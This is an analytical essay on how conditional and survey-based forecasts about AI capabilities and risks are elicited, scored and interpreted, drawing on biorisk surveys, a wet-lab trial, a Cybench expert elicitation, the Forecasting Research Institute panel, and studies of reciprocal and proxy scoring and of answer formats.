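Suppose a forecaster thinks an outcome has a 10% chance but says 30%. This worsens her score by 0.04 on average if the question is certain to resolve, but by only 0.002 if it depends on a condition that has a 5% chance of coming true. Reporting her true belief still gives her the best expected score, but she has little reason to spend much time on the question, and if she wants stricter rules for AI, she can exaggerate with almost no effect on her score. A commenter on *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* makes a similar point about traders, who may not bother to correct a price that looks wrong if they expect the market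 to be void.

Raising the stakes would restore the incentive. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* suggests opening 1,000 markets and announcing that all but one, chosen at random, will be void. Traders could use the same money in every market, so they could bet as much in each as if it were the only one. An institute that has designed ten trials but can pay for only one could use this method by asking forecasters what each trial would find, then picking one at random to run. The method wouldn't work for a question about a model's future ability, because no organiser controls that.

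Mutually exclusive conditions also limit scoring. If forecasters say what would follow from success rates of 5%, 25% and 50% in the same trial, at most one of their answers can be scored.

Even if a model reaches the score, the event forecast to follow may be so rare that its absence is only weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% if the first is right and 86% if the second is. Ten years without one would therefore barely favour the lower estimate, although the two estimates differ by a factor of five.

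### Two surveys about epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalists how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The same study produced the forecasts of when AI would match top virologists. Participants gave an overall probability, then revised it for each of thirteen suppositions about what AI could do. The suppositions dated the test results to the first quarter of 2026, which left about two years for better models to appear.

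The median expert put the overall risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Estimates rose by about as much under several other suppositions, and the generalists gave similar answers. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if leading models were also proprietary and protected against jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these forecasts, the measures would remove about 90% of the added risk. But the measures themselves may not account for the whole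 drop, since a world that adopted them would probably be more careful in other ways too.

The experts' median estimate of the risk was oddly lower if half of non-experts made influenza virus (1.25%) than if a model got a high score on a written test (1.5%), even though making the virus is much closer to an actual epidemic. With 46 experts the difference might be noise, but even equal medians would be surprising if the experts had a clear picture of how a test score leads to harm.

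The wet-lab survey put the question in terms of what novices manage to do, which leaves forecasters less to guess. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. They then estimated the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

| Imagined success rate with language models | Median risk of an outbreak |
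|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The three medians lie almost on a straight line. Each additional 10 percentage points of success adds about 0.2 points of risk, and at a success rate of zero the line gives a risk of about 0.2%. Some risk at zero makes sense, because an accident at a professional laboratory doesn't require any novices. This remaining risk also explains why risk rises proportionally less than success. In the 25% scenario, 5% of the internet-only group succeed, so language models multiply success by five, but the risk only roughly doubles.

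The forecasters disagreed far more about the level of risk than about how it would change. Before they imagined any result, the lower quartile for the overall risk was 0.005% and the upper quartile was 1%, so the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range. The median was about four times as high under the worst imagined result as under the best. Quoting "0.7%" without the quartiles therefore leaves out this disagreement.

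### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, tried to connect a cybersecurity benchmark to the success of real attacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) split an attack on a large company into six steps and asked experts about one of them, developing and deploying malware. The experts had to assume that the criminals had already broken in with targeted phishing emails and had access to the model.

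The researchers chose five Cybench tasks. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes on the easiest and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task was the hardest the model could solve. The experts knew that professional forecasters had put the chance without a model at 25%. They followed the IDEA protocol and had 15 minutes for each task.

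Seven experts answered every question, but Murray and colleagues excluded two after conversations showed that they had misread what was asked. The main result was that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise the chance of success from 25% to 40–65%. Models available at the time would raise it to 30–35%.

The experts worked in two groups, which came to very different conclusions. The averages below are for the five people with a final estimate for every task in the published data:

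| Fastest human team's time on the hardest task the model can solve | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest task, the individual answers were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. None fell between 40% and 65%, so that range describes the uncertainty of an average that none of the experts believed. Their disagreement is more informative than the average. Group A thought that many criminal groups have weak technical skills and would gain a lot from such a model. Group B thought that isolated puzzles are weak evidence about real attacks, which involve many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

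Two of the three members of group A were also inconsistent, giving a lower chance of success for the two-hour task than for the 42-minute one. A model whose hardest task takes two hours should also be able to solve the shorter task, so it can't be less useful to an attacker. One explained that the longer task seemed tedious and needed less creativity. He was judging the task itself, but the question was about everything a model that could solve it would be able to do.

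Some experts also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. They asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once in several attempts. The last question matters because a model that succeeds on one attempt in five is much less reliable than one that never fails. Shuffling the tasks would be an easy way to remove the pressure to raise estimates, and stating a success rate would make clear how reliable the model is.

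Researchers have also asked about effects on society as a whole. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. They predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how that would affect society, given several hypothetical results on tests of AI research ability. Forecasters answering such questions have to fill in even more steps between the test result and the outcome.

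### Checking answers against each other

Nobody can yet compare the 1.5% with an outcome, but organisers can check whether a person's answers fit together. Someone's overall probability of B must be an average of her probabilities with and without A:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

The last term can't be negative, so P(A) can't exceed P(B)/P(B|A). If one person puts the overall risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, and the risk given that AI matches top virologists at 1.5%, then

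P(A) ≤ 0.3/1.5 = 20%

If she also says there is a 50% chance that AI will match them in time, she contradicts herself, because that route alone would give a risk of 0.75%.

Twenty per cent is only the upper limit, which she could hold if she thought an epidemic was impossible without A. The more risk she sees in other routes, the less likely she must think A is:

| Risk without A | Implied probability of A |
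|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.2% | 8% |
| 0.3% | 0% |

The same formula shows how easily people misread the increase from 0.3% to 1.5%. Suppose she gives A a 12% chance, which is roughly what an even chance within six years implies for the first quarter of 2026 if the chance is the same every month. The risk without A must then be

(0.3% − 0.12 × 1.5%)/0.88 = 0.14%

By her own numbers, the risk is 11 times higher with A than without it. The figure of five times comes from comparing the risk with A to the overall 0.3%, which already includes the possibility of A.

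The check works only if she understood the first question as an overall probability. If she took "baseline" to mean the risk if AI stays as it is, then 0.3% is her P(B|not A) and puts no limit on P(A). Organisers can avoid the confusion by also asking for the risk without A.

Group medians don't have to pass the check. Here are three invented forecasters, each of whom is perfectly consistent:

| | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(B) | Least P(B) could be |
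|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 40% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| Third forecaster | 60% | 3% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Median | 40% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The medians look contradictory because they come from different people. The first forecaster gave the median answers for P(A) and P(B), and the second gave the median answer for P(B|A). So nobody can tell from the medians whether the experts in the biorisk study were inconsistent. The organisers would have to check each person's answers and, ideally, return any that conflict so that person can decide which number to change.

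### When the condition is already true

Soon after the biorisk survey, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that OpenAI's o3 already matched top virologists, years earlier than most respondents had expected. A respondent should move from 0.3% to 1.5% only if A was all she learned. She also learned that AI was improving much faster than she had thought, which is a reason to go above 1.5%. But the model was already in public use without any visible disaster, so perhaps a high score on this test matters less than she had assumed. Later she could learn from Hong and colleagues that models of that generation gave novices no clear advantage on the three core laboratory tasks together. Her old answer took none of this into account, so the organisers need to ask her again.

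Other forecasters did not act as if the risk had jumped either. The first round of the wet-lab survey took place months after o3's result became public, and its 77 forecasters gave a median risk of 0.3% for a very similar event, also in 2028. They were not necessarily the same people, some may not have known about o3, and they may have expected better safeguards. But if the earlier conditional answers described how informed people would react, we would expect a median noticeably closer to 1.5%.

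Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested whether people follow their own conditional probabilities. The three experiments in *Updating* compared what people believed when they supposed something was true with what they believed after learning it was. Supposing changed their beliefs less than learning did. If forecasters behave the same way, their answers about what would follow from a given score will understate how much the real result changes their minds.

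The wet-lab survey weakly suggests the opposite. The median forecast was a success rate of roughly 25%, and the trial's result was roughly 5%. On the survey's curve, a drop from 25% to 5% cuts the risk by more than half, from 0.7% to 0.3%. Among the 65 people who answered again after they saw the result, the median fell by only a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. However, these are medians again, and the curve describes a trial with newer models. A better test would compare the risk each person gave in advance for the result that occurred with the risk they gave after seeing it.

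The answers also moved closer together in the second round. That could be because the trial settled an argument about novices, or just because the forecasters had seen one another's estimates.

Organisers are less likely to ask about a condition that has already been met if they run the test on the best current models before sending out the survey. If they can't, they can ask each respondent how likely it is that some existing model meets the condition. That answer matters when interpreting the respondent's conditional estimate, because someone who answers "2%" is imagining a very different world from someone who answers "60%".

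### Are the answers worth collecting?

Supporters of conditional questions want people to commit to what a result would imply before it arrives, because afterwards anyone who dislikes it can find a reason to discount it. In the wet-lab trial, for example, 40% of participants with language models never uploaded a picture, so they may not have got the best out of the models. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the trial's researchers, mentions this and warns that such trials may underestimate what models can do in real use. The objection may well be correct, but it would be more convincing from someone who had said beforehand what success rate would worry them.

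The same researcher found the registered predictions "a very useful reference point". He urges AI companies to decide in advance what results would trigger safeguards, and to build those safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need. Companies can use a conditional forecast to set the trigger. Suppose a company decides to act when the yearly risk of an outbreak reaches 1%. Interpolating between the survey's median risk estimates for success rates of 25% and 50% gives a trigger at a success rate of about 37%.

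The answers can also show that a test isn't worth running. The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million, and a developer whose forecasters would recommend the same safeguards whatever the result could spend that money on something else. A quarter of the forecasters in the wet-lab survey already put the risk at 1% or more, so by their estimates the developer in this example should act before any trial. For forecasters who put the risk below 0.005%, even a success rate of 50% might not be enough to justify acting. A trigger of 37% would match the median view, but many of the forecasters would disagree with it.

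Critics reply that these forecasts are still guesses, however precisely they are recorded. The experts have never seen an AI-enabled epidemic and may never learn how accurate their answers were. They gave nearly the same number for the virology test and the influenza scenario, and the two Cybench groups gave very different estimates after hearing different arguments. Committing to an arbitrary number doesn't make it less arbitrary, and a developer that follows it may ignore better evidence that arrives later.

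One response is to show where the number comes from. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a six-parameter model to estimate the yearly risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The parameters include how many people could make a virus, how many would try, and how often an attack would start an epidemic. Righetti assumed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus and could also help plan an attack, which raised the estimated risk from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

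Righetti's model still relies on guesses. His 90% range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13%, and some of the parameters are as hard to check as the 1.5% in the biorisk study. But people can revise the model one parameter at a time, which they can't do with a single number from a survey. A critic who thinks Righetti has overestimated how many people would try can change that number and see how the estimate changes. When a trial measures how many novices succeed, Righetti can replace one guess with data.

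Conditional questions are easier to defend when the outcome is close to the test. Most of the wet-lab forecasters thought that success in the trial would be closely linked to being able to make an influenza virus, and less closely to an outbreak. A laboratory could study the first link with a harmless stand-in. An organiser could also ask how many novices would complete the three core tasks with a model that scores 60% on the laboratory benchmark. If a model reached that score and someone repeated the trial, the organiser would know the answer within months. METR's researcher proposes trials about twice a year, which would slowly build up a record of whose conditional forecasts come true. That record would not cover the last step, from what novices can do in a laboratory to how many people die, which may account for most of the disagreement about risk.

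## How the form of a question changes what the number means

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. Under "rapid progress", AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and beats any human software engineer. Under "slow progress", it is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard problems in a new way. "Moderate progress" lies in between. The institute asked the experts what percentage of the panel's members would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although it had not asked for that probability.

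### What the 23% could mean

A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, spotted the mistake, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out its effects. The institute had described one question in three ways:

| Place | Question | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main text of the report | How likely is rapid progress? | A probability about AI |
| Footnote | How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | A probability about the panel's verdict |
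| The survey itself | What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | A share of people |

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel's most common answer to be "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. Her probability for that verdict is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

More than 40% of that figure comes from cases where the panel is wrong. If she thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong either way, the answer is 28%. If she thinks the panel can't be wrong, the answer equals her own belief.

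A share is different again. A politician who will probably win 55% of the vote has a much better than 55% chance of winning the election. Suppose the panel has 57 members, and the forecaster thinks that about 51 of them will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and about 11 if it isn't. She has to give one number, although she expects one of two very different results. Her best answer depends on how the organisers score it:

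| Her answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 people | 368 | 9.2 |
| 20 people | 283 | 14.1 |
| 51 people | 1,232 | 30.8 |

Under squared error, which the institute used, the best answer is the average of the two results weighted by their probabilities, about 20 people, or 35% of the panel. Absolute error would make the best answer the more likely result, 11 people, or about 19%. (The blog post puts 49 and 13 people in the two cases, which would make the best answers 21 and 13.) With absolute error, a forecaster would answer 11 whether she gave rapid progress a 5% chance or a 45% chance, so her answer would reveal almost nothing about her belief.

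The chance of a "rapid" verdict and the expected share choosing "rapid" are nearly equal here only because the example uses 90% and 20% for both. If instead 60% of the panel would choose "rapid" when it is true and 30% when it is false, and everyone else would choose the same alternative, the majority would always be right. The chance of a "rapid" verdict would then be 23%, but the expected share would be 37%.

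Nobody can work backwards from the share to the belief without knowing what the forecaster thinks of the panel. If she answers 23% and understands the scoring, her belief could be any of these:

| Share choosing "rapid" if it is true | Share choosing "rapid" if it is false | Her belief in rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 60% | 10% | 26% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

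The respondents probably didn't do this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it about the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted he had misread it. The published average therefore probably mixes at least two kinds of answer, and the institute can't separate them.

### Why ask about a panel at all?

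People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a plain question about AI progress impossible to score, but the institute can count its members' votes. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, gave another reason for asking about votes. Suppose a stubborn expert will call progress "rapid" whatever happens. His prediction of how the other experts will vote is then more useful than his own opinion, and the institute can reward him for getting it right.

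titotal accepted that some questions should be scoreable, but replied that a single question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of his colleagues. Someone who predicts a 50% chance of a "rapid" verdict may think that progress is a coin toss and the panel reliable. He may also think that the members will answer at random. A commenter on the blog post suggested a further benefit, which is that people may be more honest about unpopular opinions if they can attribute them to others. That benefit also depends on respondents using their own opinion to predict the panel's.

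The institute corrected all three passages. In the corrected report, the average expert predicts that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". Karger said the error did not greatly affect the results, because the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. The question was one of 18, but only a few were about AI progress in general, and the institute had cited this one twice when it announced the panel.

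The panel's three years of surveys began in 2025, so the institute will have to survey the members again in 2030 to score the question. Those who reply may not be typical of the whole panel.

### Reciprocal scoring

The panel will at least vote after the events, whereas some methods score a forecast straight away by comparing it with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes one such method, in which organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the others to work hard and report honestly, her best guess about their median should be her best guess about the truth.

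Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and who win a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each outcome is stable, because no one would gain by changing their answer alone. But if two of them know that the third always does the careful work, they can match her only by doing it too. They must also believe that careful work will lead everyone to the same answer.

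The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of that month. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and a second group prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters also took part.

| Group | Number of people | Median error, standardised (lower is better) |
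|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Prizes by lottery | 433 | −0.34 |
| Superforecasters, with prizes for accuracy | 17 | −0.87 |

The two scored groups were almost equally accurate, and both did better than the lottery group. However, the margin of error on the difference between them was roughly 0.14, so reciprocal scoring could have lost most of the 0.19 improvement without the study detecting it. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse. The questions were about well-documented quantities less than four weeks ahead. People who try to predict a superforecaster's answer about oil prices will look up the price of oil, but they may have nothing similar to look up for a test that nobody has run.

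In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when both teams read the same sources. Their combined median forecast for 2021, without any new policy, was about 110,000 deaths, but the actual number had reached nearly 317,000 by late September.

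### When it pays to guess the crowd

A formula from Karger and colleagues shows what could go wrong. A forecaster who reports *f* tries to maximise

−*α*(*f* − truth)² − *π*(*f* − others' average)² − cost of effort

where *α* is how much she cares about the truth and *π* is the size of the prize. Her best report is an average of her guess about the truth and her guess about the others, weighted by *α* and *π*. In their model the two guesses are the same, because forecasters have no information in common before they start work.

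Forecasters usually share some information. Suppose everyone has read an article predicting that a model will score 40% on the laboratory benchmark. One forecaster has also studied some sample tasks, which suggest 70%. She trusts both sources equally, so her honest forecast is 55%. She expects the other forecasters' private evidence to average 55% too. If each of them reports the midpoint between 40% and their own evidence, their median will be about 47.5%, and she should report that under reciprocal scoring. But if they all make the same adjustment, their median will be about 44%, so she should go lower. If she cares only about the prize, repeating this adjustment brings her forecast down to 40%, and nobody's private evidence has any effect. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, and expects the others to do the same, she reports 50%.

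Large teams that share what they know reduce this problem. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding some piece of evidence, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), so a forecaster can assume that the other team has it too. In practice, forecasters seem to hold back a little. Of 19 people who completed an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference at about 15%.

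People can also misjudge what others will forecast. In the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Under reciprocal scoring, that mistake would have lowered their scores even if they were right about AI.

Proxy scoring doesn't ask anyone to predict the crowd. The forecaster gives her own probability, and organisers score it against a stand-in for the outcome, such as the average of everyone's forecasts. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, proved when this rewards honesty. If she reports *y* and expects the stand-in to average *m*, her expected penalty is

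(*y* − *m*)² + variance of the stand-in

As with the Brier score, only the first part depends on her report, so she does best to report *m*. Honest reporting is therefore her best strategy only if the stand-in equals the true probability on average. If she believes the probability is 30% but expects a biased crowd to say 15%, she does best to report 15%.

Witkowski and colleagues tried the method on old forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. They took 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered many of the same questions and checked how often scores on a set of 30 questions identified the better forecaster. Proxy scores did so an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better, because a crowd forecast of 70%, for example, is less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome. But these forecasters had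 competed on ordinary accuracy. Closeness to the crowd was a sign of skill when nobody was rewarded for it, and rewarding it might change that.

Making forecasts close to the crowd's seems to be a relatively good sign of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed more than 40 ways of identifying skilled forecasters and ranked measures of agreement with other forecasters behind only measures based on real outcomes, and ahead of intelligence tests and subject expertise.

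The method is much less safe where the whole crowd may be wrong in the same direction, as superforecasters were in 2022 about the Mathematical Olympiad. Suppose organisers had used their 2.3% as the stand-in for the outcome:

| Forecast | Penalty against the crowd's 2.3% | Brier score after AI succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0 | 0.95 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The proxy score would have ranked the two forecasters in the wrong order, and an organiser who gave more weight to high scorers would have increased the crowd's error. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend proxy scores in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a supplement to scoring against real outcomes. For AI evaluations, organisers could include some questions that will resolve within months and check whether the people closest to the crowd are also the most accurate.

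### Percentages and odds

Even a direct question about a probability can get very different answers in different formats. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the risk of human extinction by 2100. It first asked for percentages. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" and showed them ten examples, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

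| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where numbers below 1% are rare, and odds in discussions of lotteries and lightning. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may therefore write "2%" in one format and "1 in a million" in the other. The examples could have mattered as much as the format, because several of them were extremely unlikely events. To separate the two effects, organisers would need four groups, one for each format with and without examples.

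Superforecasters and specialists may be less affected because they use probabilities more often, but these two surveys covered only the public. A quarter of the forecasters in the wet-lab survey gave percentages of 0.005% or less, but that doesn't show that they would have given equivalent answers if asked for odds.

Comparing a probability with that of a familiar event can help people notice when they have given an answer they don't mean. Someone who puts extinction by 2100 at "1 in 15 million" is claiming that it is less likely than a particular newborn becoming president, and someone who answers "5%" is claiming that it is more likely than rolling two sixes with a pair of dice. Organisers can show respondents the relevant comparison and let them revise their answers.

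Smaller changes of format also matter. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people gave fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% when they marked a line than when they typed a number. The difference was largest among people who were less comfortable with numbers. Marking a line helps if people would otherwise type "50%" to mean "no idea", but it is little use for rare events, because on a 10-centimetre line a probability of 0.005% is 0.005 millimetres from the end. Bruine de Bruin and Carman also tested a line with a magnifier.

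### Years, tasks and occupations

Organisers can ask about timing by fixing the year and asking for a probability ("How likely is this by 2035?") or by fixing the probability and asking for a year ("When will the chance reach 50%?"). A consistent forecaster who answers 2035 to the second question would answer 50% to the first.

AI Impacts, a project that surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, has found that people tend to expect later dates when it asks for the chance of an event by a given year than when it asks for the year by which the event has a given chance. A respondent might name 2035 as the year for a 50% chance, but put the chance by 2035 at only 35%. Neither answer is a better measure of her real view. AI Impacts therefore gives each format to some of its respondents and combines the results, so that the estimate at least doesn't depend on the choice of a single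 format.

The same surveys found a much larger gap between two descriptions of nearly the same event. In 2023, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task.

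The occupation questions first asked respondents about particular jobs, including one that they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about the hardest case first may have led them to expect a longer wait. Some may also have thought that an occupation involves trust or responsibility as well as tasks. Whatever the reason, someone who quotes "AI researchers expect this by 2047" is giving only one of two dates that are 69 years apart.

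A forecasting question about a new evaluation can describe either the task, such as "find the mistake in each of these 200 records", or a job, such as "do the job of a specialist who investigates failed experiments". A forecaster asked about the job may think of dealing with colleagues or handling equipment, neither of which is in the test.

### Options that leave something out

The three scenarios in the panel's question had no option for very little progress. Even under "slow progress", AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Critics thought this was a lot to expect by 2030. A co-author of the survey replied that some people had the opposite complaint, that AI had nearly reached the slow scenario already. Respondents were therefore disagreeing about the present as well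 as the future, and their answers don't separate the two disagreements.

The question asked for the best match, so "slow" also covered everything below it. Every forecast therefore had an option, but choosing "slow" didn't necessarily mean expecting that exact scenario. Suppose a survey describes three scenarios in which the best model scores 40%, 60% or 80% on the laboratory benchmark. Anyone who expects a score below 50% should choose the first. If 28% of respondents choose it, we can't conclude that they all expect 40%, since some of them may expect 5%. The institute agreed to add the words "best matching" to its results. More options would distinguish between these respondents, but the author pointed out that each extra scenario makes the survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers.

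A question can also become impossible to resolve after people have forecast it, as happened to AI Digest's survey question on persuasion when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk categories. If the developer's decision to drop a category depends on the result, the best forecast changes. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of reaching the high level in some category, and the developer drops the category in half of the cases where the model would reach that level and in a tenth of the others. The model then reaches the high level in about 27% of the cases where the question can still be resolved, so 27% is the best forecast if only resolved questions are scored.

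| Rule if the developer drops the category | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| An independent evaluator decides | 40% |
| The question is void | 27% |
| The question resolves as "no" | 20% |

The middle figure is 0.4 × 0.5 divided by the total chance that the category survives, 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9. All three forecasts come from the same belief about the model. If the organisers don't state the rule in advance, each forecaster will assume one, and the published median will combine forecasts made under different rules.

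### Writing a better question

For the panel, titotal proposed asking each person for three estimates: their own probability of rapid progress, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid. The second is the easiest to score. To score the third, somebody has to decide whether progress was rapid, which the panel's vote was supposed to avoid. If a survey has room for only two questions, the first two are the better choice.

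An institute that wants to know whether AI can replace specialists in diagnosing failed experiments could use a similar set:

| What it measures | Question | Can organisers score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How likely is it that, by the end of 2030, AI will diagnose failed experiments as well as a typical specialist? | No |
| Expected verdict | How likely is it that most members of a named panel will agree in January 2031 that it does? | Yes |
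| Expected test result | How likely is it that a model will score at least 60% on version 1 of the benchmark, in a run by the institute, before 2031? | Yes |

A respondent who answers 20%, 25% and 70% probably thinks the benchmark is much easier than the job. A reader who saw only her third answer might take her for an optimist about AI. Her first answer can't be scored, but her record on the other two questions gives some idea of how seriously to take it.

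The wording next to the answer box matters most, because people may forget the start of a long question by the time they answer. The labels "percentage of panellists" and "your own probability" should appear there and in every later summary of the result. For risks below about 1%, the survey can show each answer as both a percentage and a frequency, so that a person who types 0.01% also sees "1 in 10,000".

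If a question's format might affect the answers, organisers can give a different version to each random half of the sample and publish both results. They can also give each person both versions at different times, so that differences between people don't affect the comparison. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, used this second design with 1,147 people, who answered some questions in the first of seven surveys and again in the fifth with the formats reversed.

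Interviewing a few people before a survey goes out will catch many misreadings. The Forecasting Research Institute had to drop another of the panel's questions, on students' use of AI, from its analysis because so many people misunderstood it. If a fifth of respondents would misread a question, and an organiser asks ten people to explain in their own words what their number means, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one will reveal the problem.
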